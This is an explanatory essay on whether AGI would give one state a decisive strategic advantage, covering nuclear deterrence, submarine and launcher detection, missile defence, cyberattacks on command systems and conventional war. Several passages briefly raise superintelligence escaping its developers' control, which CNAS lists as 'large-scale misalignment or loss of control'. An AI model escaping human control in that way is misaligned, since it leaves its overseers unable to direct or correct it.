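# Arguments that AGI would not give one state a decisive strategic advantage

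## What would it mean for AGI to be decisive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and a few think it already has. Many people in Washington believe that the United States and China are racing for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how that belief took hold. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI, wins.

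The urgency of the race to AGI comes from an expectation that the first state to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe this expectation in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and warn that an all-out race driven by it would endanger the United States itself. Sceptics think the expectation is mistaken, arguing that nuclear deterrence would persist, war would stay costly, armies and factories would adapt slowly, and rivals would copy the leader or find ways to counter it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean.

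### The terms

Analysts who agree about what a given AI system could do may still disagree about whether AGI would be decisive, because they define AGI differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines it as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system that pursues complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A state with the first kind of AI would have something like a very large and cheap skilled workforce. A state with the second could match the best living missile engineer with an AI, and run as many copies of it as its computers allowed.

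Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks that it would transform geopolitics, but adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that it "is not a given". The boldest claims of dominance are about superintelligence, so they apply to AGI only if the first state to build AGI also reaches superintelligence well before anyone else.

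Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff would take months, and a slow one many years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI develops a better successor in less time than the last one took. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers. The paper's argument needs far less than a millionfold gain, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

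The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "decisive strategic advantage" its standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" to achieve "complete world domination". One possible result is what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. His definition fits a company or a laboratory as well as a government. For a state, it means a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear-armed ones.

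That standard is demanding, and it depends on what rivals can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also treats domination as much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since a dominant state may have to be safe from present and future attack. The United States and Russia can devastate each other now, but neither can dominate the other.

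Historical examples of a decisive strategic advantage are hard to find. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice brought down an empire of millions. Others answered that imported disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The same participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by using its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle that counterfactual, but the United States did hold a nuclear monopoly for four years and could not dictate terms to its main rival.

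### The case for a decisive advantage

The best-known version of the claim is in *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. If they worked on weapons, they could repeat the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles, in less than a decade.

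Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can mean in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug into defensive positions, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

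If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, each calendar year brings ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of technology, which matches the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. A one-year lead equals only ten. If AI only doubled the normal pace, a three-year lead would equal six. The comparison therefore depends on the size of the speed-up and on how much of it reaches equipment that soldiers can use. The coalition fought with weapons its members had spent years buying and training on, against a state without nuclear weapons. Destroying an army also falls short of imposing one's will on a government, let alone on all governments. The coalition stopped once it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, with Saddam Hussein still in power.

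Besides the comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The first superintelligences might then win before they were widely deployed, for instance by hacking a rival's forces and shutting them down. He also expects the advantage to hold against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Over a longer period, he expects growth of tens of per cent a year to make the leader's economy far larger than the others.

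He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down", though he holds that no godlike advance is necessary for a decisive advantage. He also concedes that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models from American laboratories unless security improves greatly. And he expects a limited window, after the leader has superintelligence but before it has yielded a physical advantage such as missile defence, in which rivals would try to disable the leader's computing clusters.

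*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. It could come from weapons such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. That would take something like sensors that reveal submarines throughout the ocean, the ability to pinpoint mobile launchers, or a missile shield that stops retaliation.

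Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the sense used here. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a possibility, but they doubt that rivals would let a state pursue it, since preventive sabotage would be easier than living under another state's monopoly. Their distinction between strategic monopoly and subnuclear dominance is useful even to readers who reject the rest of the paper, because evidence for subnuclear dominance is often mistaken for evidence of strategic monopoly. An AI that could black out a country would be a terrible weapon, but it would not by itself stop that country's submarines from launching nuclear missiles.

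### Five links

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert expectations, summarises the "dominance doctrine" in three steps: automated AI research gives one actor a lead that others cannot close, the actor turns that lead into overwhelming military power, and it uses or threatens to use that power to shut down every other AI programme. The middle step combines several others, so the full argument has five steps. Each family of sceptical arguments bears on some of these more than others.

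| Link | What the leader must do | The main sceptical arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Get far enough ahead in AI, which may take more than being first | Progress is gradual, so no single step is decisive |
| Weapons or wealth | Turn AI into working designs, or into much faster growth | Experiments, energy and materials limit the pace, whatever the quality of the ideas |
| Fielding at scale | Build in quantity, train people, reorganise forces and firms | Factories, procurement and institutions adapt slowly |
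| Defeat of countermeasures | Overcome whatever a rival can do in reply, including nuclear retaliation | Deterrence persists, cheap counters keep war costly, victims of cyberattack recover |
| Time | Finish before rivals catch up | Rivals steal, copy, sabotage or do their own research |

The capability link is the least obvious of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that enthusiasts for racing seem to imagine some stage N of AI progress at which the leader beats everyone still at stage N−1. Perhaps there is no such stage, and an AI at stage 30 might dominate a world stuck at stage 15 but give no such power over a rival at stage 29. In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, made the related point that if the resources that matter changed overnight, an organisation with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent, whereas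 a slow change would not matter much because others would adjust.

Rendall and colleagues report several doubts about the later links. One is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

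Since the claim needs all five links, it is less likely than the weakest of them. Someone who gave each link an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33 per cent. Sceptics should be careful with this multiplication because the links share causes. A very fast takeoff, for example, would widen the capability lead, speed up weapons design and leave rivals less time. Even so, one link that fails regardless is enough to make the claim false, and for a nuclear-armed rival the obvious candidate is the defeat of countermeasures.

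Suppose a rival reaches each capability L months after the leader, and turning a capability into fielded weapons takes the leader T months and the rival R months. The leader then has the better weapons for L + R − T months, and must overcome all resistance in that window. If the lead is 12 months and both sides need 36 months to field weapons, the window lasts 12 months, but it opens three years after the breakthrough, and the rival may have had three years of warning. If the rival can copy proven designs and needs only 24 months, the window disappears. Hacking needs few factories, so its window could open almost at once, which helps to explain why Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of months begins with hacking. This calculation leaves out a rival with a secure second strike, meaning the assured ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Against such a rival,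 a longer window helps only if the leader can use it to remove that ability.

The whole argument also assumes that the leader controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues say this belief separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence would escape everyone's control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that although an intelligence explosion might widen the lead, haste would also raise the risk of the state losing control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage to use.

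### Turning capability into power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose if AGI existed or were imminent, leaving open whether it will arrive. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply its AGI to specific valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them at a better price than the alternatives. The report adds that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

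The report names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- consolidated influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- downstream political effects.

Proponents of a decisive advantage usually expect it to come from growth or weapons. Influence over information is a softer power that could matter a great deal without subduing anyone by force. Loss of control could wipe out everything the leader had gained. Political effects could strengthen or weaken the leader, and the report recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on American society and preserve domestic cohesion.

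CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The phases may blur, because AGI might not arrive in a single event and outsiders might not be able to observe its arrival. It is also unclear whether the two states are pursuing the same goal. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, finds that China does not currently pursue AGI as a formally defined national goal, although its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it.

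The analysis describes itself as "informed speculation", so its value lies in the questions it raises for anyone who predicts dominance. But it also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, which makes little sense unless the state in second place can still recover. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner has a "theory of victory" that connects its AI to an outcome worth having.

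### What "not decisive" leaves open

An advantage can be very large without being decisive. A state with subnuclear dominance might win every conventional war it chose to fight, or cripple a rival's infrastructure, but still be unable to dictate terms to a nuclear power such as Russia or China. That limit would offer little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons.

An economic lead from AGI might also last. RAND has proposed the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", which a country gains when its early lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing dominance instead of a temporary head start. A country could hold such an advantage for decades without being able to disarm anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the contest would still be different without a decisive strategic advantage to win. They point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. Without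 a finishing line, the states that come second lose wealth and influence, but the winner cannot dominate all of them together, and they may catch up in time.

The belief that AGI would be decisive can be dangerous even if it is false. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues note, so two governments may each conclude that they are ahead and go to war expecting to win. Fear of a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use any, could make leaders quicker to launch their own in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

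## Could AGI disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A state that led the world in AGI might be far richer and better armed than a nuclear rival and still be unable to protect its own cities. James Fearon explains why in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that a state can use nuclear weapons on an adversary's population without first defeating its army. In earlier wars, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy. With a secure second strike, even a poor and weak state can make conquest too dangerous to attempt.

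Fearon's example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. In an earlier age it would have needed a major power to protect it from a determined invader, but its nuclear forces now make it quite secure without one. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to stop North Korea's weapons programme. The example is imperfect because North Korea could also hit Seoul with a conventional missile barrage, which would give any invader pause. Russia is a similar case. In a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed it with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani. He said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow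 on issues that Moscow cares about enough.

Fearon compares intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as the balance of forces. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about staying in power than his adversaries care about removing him.

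A rough calculation shows how AGI could change such an auction. Suppose a state will accept a risk of nuclear war as long as the risk multiplied by the expected damage is less than the value of the prize. If it expects damage of 100 and values the prize at 2, it will accept a risk of up to 2 per cent. Better tanks would change neither number. If AGI let it destroy most of the rival's weapons first, reducing the expected damage to 10, it would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. A rival fighting for its survival would still accept more risk, but the leader would have a large advantage in disputes over lesser stakes.

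Nuclear deterrence protects only interests that a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

To escape the auction, the leader would have to make retaliation impossible. Lalwani describes three ways to do this: destroy the rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down after launch, or disable the networks through which its leaders would order retaliation. Fearon doubts that any of them would work, even for a superintelligence. He thinks it is pointless to argue about an AI that can do anything physics allows, and instead looks for things that no AI could do. No AI could predict which line of attack a general will choose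 by tossing a coin in private, or the result of a long chain of interactions that nobody has observed. He makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which could defeat any precaution that relies on people. He suspects that nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems in that case.

### Destroying weapons before launch

Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce", and the best evidence that such attacks are becoming easier predates the current debate about AGI. Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College summarised it in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 paper in *International Security*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Better accuracy has made hardening less effective. A single warhead from an American submarine had about a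 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

If a rival has 200 silos and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an attack with one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos intact. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, two warheads per silo would leave about two intact, and three would destroy all 200 about 82 per cent of the time. Planners used to limit themselves to two missile warheads per target for fear that one explosion would destroy the next incoming warhead. According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, greater accuracy has largely removed that limit. It also allows smaller explosions, because a warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its yield. Halving the average miss therefore lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth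 as powerful. Smaller warheads that explode in the air cause little or no fallout, and a leader who expected to kill far fewer civilians might be more willing to attack.

Silos have known positions, but their owner can launch the missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land. The success of a disarming strike therefore depends mostly on destroying the forces that move and hide.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Winter-Levy notes that the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state leading in AI could build such a system.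 Radar satellites would detect the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use laser pulses to find submarines up to 200 metres down, including stationary ones, though only in clear weather. Since satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

A leading state could not fill the oceans with drones in secret, so the submarines' owner would have time to respond, for example by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate close to home, where their own navies can protect them and attack foreign drones. A colleague of Fearon's suggests moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Winter-Levy also cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent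 for the next 20 years and beyond.

Lieber and Press report that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment, without AI. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But he says the United States was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A nuclear power can therefore keep its deterrent even if its submarines are vulnerable for years, provided it has other nuclear weapons.

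Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas dispute how much of this applies to modern American submarines. In the published exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), they objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking these submarines vulnerable. That would be somewhat reassuring if China led in AGI, but if the United States led, it would have to find Russian and Chinese submarines instead.

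Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting and move short distances at night or under cloud. Finding these trucks is a more familiar job for AI, because intelligence agencies already hold more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. Winter-Levy explains that most unclassified models assume the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. AI would help by shrinking that area.

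The area a launcher could be in depends on its speed and on the time between its last sighting and the warhead's arrival. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in 10 minutes, which cuts the area to about 140 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads per launcher in the first case and two in the second. Faster launchers help the defender, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area.

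Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A state can string netting over roads, build dummy launchers and choose launcher routes at random. It can keep bombers in the air, and in a crisis it could shoot down the satellites that watch its forces. The main drawback is added danger. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a rival could mistake attacks on its satellites for the start of a war. Fearon's last resorts are more dangerous still. A state that feared for its missiles could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the adversary's own country.

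### Can enough computing power find everything?

Finding hidden forces requires sensor fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors into one picture of what is where. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that this problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could finish in a useful time. Fearon broadly agrees, and reports Geist's view that even quantum computers might not help.

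The number of ways to match detections from different sensors can grow quickly. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the contacts in one list with those in the other. With a third sensor there are about 13 trillion, and every convincing decoy makes the lists longer. A large count doesn't by itself make the problem too hard to solve, because good methods often find the right answer without trying every possibility. Missing information is harder to overcome. If a submarine has left no trace in any sensor, no amount of computing can locate it.

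Winter-Levy doubts he would go as far as Geist, though he agrees the problems are very hard. Press is more sceptical, pointing out that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more recordings of submarines and launchers. AI may also improve deception, as Geist argues, by helping the hider place decoys and mimic the signals of real weapons. Press acknowledges the dispute, but notes that even sceptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to lose some confidence that their weapons would survive.

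Even if Geist is right, he rules out only a guaranteed answer, and a leader might act on a probable one. The case for deterrence then depends on how likely complete success would have to be before a leader would act.

### The odds of complete success

A rival with 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers would present 112 targets. If the leading state had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, which is a generous assumption, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 32 per cent (0.99^112), provided each attack succeeded or failed independently. On average, about one target would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leading state would need about a 99.91 per cent chance against each, or fewer than one failure per thousand attempts.

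One survivor could be enough. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The low chance of complete success depends heavily on the assumption that each attack succeeds or fails independently, which AGI might make false. A single breakthrough in surveillance could improve the odds against many targets at once. In the extreme case, every attack relies on one system that works 99 per cent of the time, so the leader destroys either all 112 targets or none. Each target still has a 99 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 32 to 99 per cent.

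A breakthrough confined to the oceans would achieve much less. If the leader could destroy all 12 submarines with certainty but still had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, its chance of complete success would rise only to about 37 per cent. Keeping several kinds of nuclear force provides this protection, which Britain lacks because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Pimpale's proposal is more worrying than a better sonar because the same radar satellites would search for both submarines and launchers.

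But relying on one system creates a single point of failure. If the leader's advisers thought it 80 per cent likely that the system would work in a real war, they could put the chance of complete success no higher than 80 per cent, however well the system had performed in exercises. If it failed, the leader would face the rival's whole force rather than one surviving submarine. The rival could also focus on defeating that system, for example by destroying satellites.

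Nobody could test such an attack in advance. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an untested operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Simulations would help, but they depend on what the leading state knows about forces that its rival has done its best to conceal. Lalwani asks whether a president, told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, would believe it, and whether he would risk the country by acting on it.

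Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much certainty a leader would demand before trying to disarm a rival. Press describes optimists, who think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will deter most rational leaders, and pessimists, who want retaliation to be certain because deterrence also has to work on desperate and enraged leaders. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when designing their forces. China was the exception for years, but it has since begun building a force that would ensure it could retaliate.

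There is also disagreement about the value of a strike that only partly succeeds. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long included a different view, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that a state able to limit the damage can make more credible threats. On this second view, AGI would bring real coercive power well before it made a perfect first strike possible, because the leader could take greater risks in a crisis. The leader still could not dictate terms to a rival that was fighting for its survival and could destroy even a few cities.

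### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike by intercepting the missiles that survived it, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 13 per cent.

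A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch from the other side of the world, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy describes American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could speed up decisions, help design lighter interceptors, and learn to tell real warheads from decoys. But learning to spot decoys would require reliable data on them, and the rival could hide that data or stage misleading missile tests.

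Missile defence hardware is improving too. According to Press, new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as their predecessors, which lets a few ships defend a continent-sized area. He thinks better defences weaken a retaliatory force that a first strike has already reduced, though he does not expect an impenetrable shield.

The strongest argument for effective missile defence is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. Suppose a new nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A rival can then always add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could reverse this. If AI automates most of the design, engineering and paperwork behind aerospace hardware, the leader's interceptors might cost $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could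 then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States considered in the 1980s as Brilliant Pebbles and abandoned because of its cost.

The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile it is meant to stop, and the rival could restore its cost advantage with decoys. If each missile released nine cheap decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, the leader would need ten interceptors for every missile.

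Even a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors is ambitious on Pimpale's figures. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and the direct cost of making and launching rockets makes up 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, direct costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects AI to reduce direct costs somewhat, because they include engineers' work and because the price of components such as satellite sensors mostly reflects research and testing. But automating intellectual work would not be enough on its own to cut the cost of interceptors tenfold.

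A rival could also avoid the shield. Fearon suggests hypersonic missiles, or weapons in partial orbit, that change course at random as they fly. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear weapon over long distances underwater. States could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into a country as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already done something similar with conventional weapons, sneaking drones deep into Russia and using them to attack airfields. Hiding nuclear weapons abroad would create a new risk of theft or accident, but a missile shield would not stop weapons that were already inside the country.

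### Disabling command and control

A rival whose missiles survive still has to order their launch. It does this through nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that detect an attack, carry orders and connect leaders with their forces. The US networks consist of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and underground bunkers. A state with AGI might find software flaws that let it blind these systems, forge orders or delay a response while its own missiles were in flight.

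Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten deterrence, and the hardest to assess from outside because governments keep the details secret. Pimpale thinks an outright takeover of early-warning systems is unlikely, but expects AI to find flaws that could be used to confuse or delay them. Anthropic's Mythos model has already discovered software vulnerabilities.

A cyberattack would disable the networks only temporarily, however. As Fearon points out, the weapons would still exist, so the leader would also have to destroy them or overthrow the rival's government before it restored communications. The malware would also have to stay undetected in some of the world's best-guarded networks, and the leader could not test it on the real target without risking war.

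The defences are well understood. A state can physically separate critical systems from other networks, use a variety of software and radio frequencies, and give its forces printed tables of random codes. American designers already avoid making nuclear weapons depend on outside signals. Press notes that a weapon able to receive navigation updates would give an enemy a way to interfere with it.

States can also arrange for retaliation without a functioning government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system designed to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to have been destroyed. If countries fear AGI, Goldstein and Salib expect more of them to adopt such measures, or to let more people order a launch so that killing the president would not prevent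 one. They call these strategies "extraordinarily dangerous", because each raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A state leading in AGI could therefore fail to disarm its rival and end up in greater danger because of the rival's precautions.

### Would countermeasures arrive in time?

All of these countermeasures take time, and a rival that could eventually restore its deterrent might be exposed in the meantime. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. A window of vulnerability opens if adaptation is slower, either because AI is advancing very quickly or because the state's bureaucracy is slow.

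*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

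The authors present this as a thought experiment and say that nobody can yet estimate how much AI will speed up military science, but they identify a plausible route. Superconducting sensors are very good at detecting the magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them more practical at sea. AI is showing promise in the search for such materials, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough as of February 2026.

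The scenario shows that a state cannot rely on replacing its submarines in time. But even with a century of progress in sensor science, the leader would still have to manufacture an enormous sensor network, deploy it across the oceans and defend it near a rival's coast. The rival can respond without building new submarines. It can keep its existing ones in defended waters, deploy decoys, move some of its warheads to launchers or bombers, and launch on warning. These measures could take months or a few years, much less than the life of a submarine, though some would make an accidental war more likely.

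A rival also has to know that it is in danger before it can respond. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would see new satellites and underwater sensors being deployed and have time to prepare. But better analysis of data that the leader already collects could be nearly invisible. If an AI suddenly learned to recognise Chinese launchers in existing satellite images, China might not find out until a war. Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable to a surprise advance than submarines, because the satellite images already exist and ocean-wide sensors do not.

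Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even after a fast takeoff. A government would still have to test the system, rewrite its plans and rehearse the attack without alarming the other side, and its leaders would have to be willing to use hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a planned attack would be unlikely even if the odds of success improved, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A threatened government might also attack the leading state's AI programme before it matured.

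Pimpale thinks that waiting would favour the leader, because a rival that builds more silos and submarines could pay more for each one than the leader pays to defeat it. A treaty might limit satellites and interceptors, but he doubts that a leader would sign one that benefited only its rival. His reasoning is strongest against expensive countermeasures and much weaker against cheap ones such as netting, dummy launchers and randomly chosen routes, which can impose large costs on the searcher.

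Lieber and Press expect powerful states to be able to protect their arsenals, but expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle. A leading state with AGI might therefore one day be able to disarm North Korea. But a decisive strategic advantage would also require disarming Russia and China, which have far more weapons, more ways to deliver them, and the money to replace systems that become vulnerable.

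## Would AGI win conventional wars?

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those that do would not risk nuclear war over every place they care about. A state leading in AGI might therefore hope to win any war that stayed conventional. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects such a state to have real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. Weisiger considers two ways AGI could outperform human commanders, by making better decisions and by making faster ones.

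### Better decisions

Armies at war quickly learn not to be predictable. They can do this by choosing at random among several options, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a general can attack in the north or the south, and the defender can hold only one of them strongly. The attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against the weak side and 20 per cent of the time against the strong side. A defending AI that learned the general's habits would always hold the side he attacks, keeping his chance of success at 20 per cent. But if he decides by tossing a coin, he succeeds half the time, however clever the AI is.

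Tossing a coin protects the general from a cleverer opponent but not from a stronger one. If AGI gave the defender enough good weapons to hold both sides strongly, the general's chance of success would fall back to 20 per cent. Weisiger's claim that even a perfect intelligence would often lose is therefore most convincing when the two forces are similar in strength.

He adds that an AGI might have blind spots. Current AI solves difficult problems and then fails at basic reasoning, and a motivated enemy would look for such failures. Soldiers already exploit such failures in much simpler machines. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones. Some of these drones fly back to where they last had a signal, so the unit can keep them circling until they run out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off.

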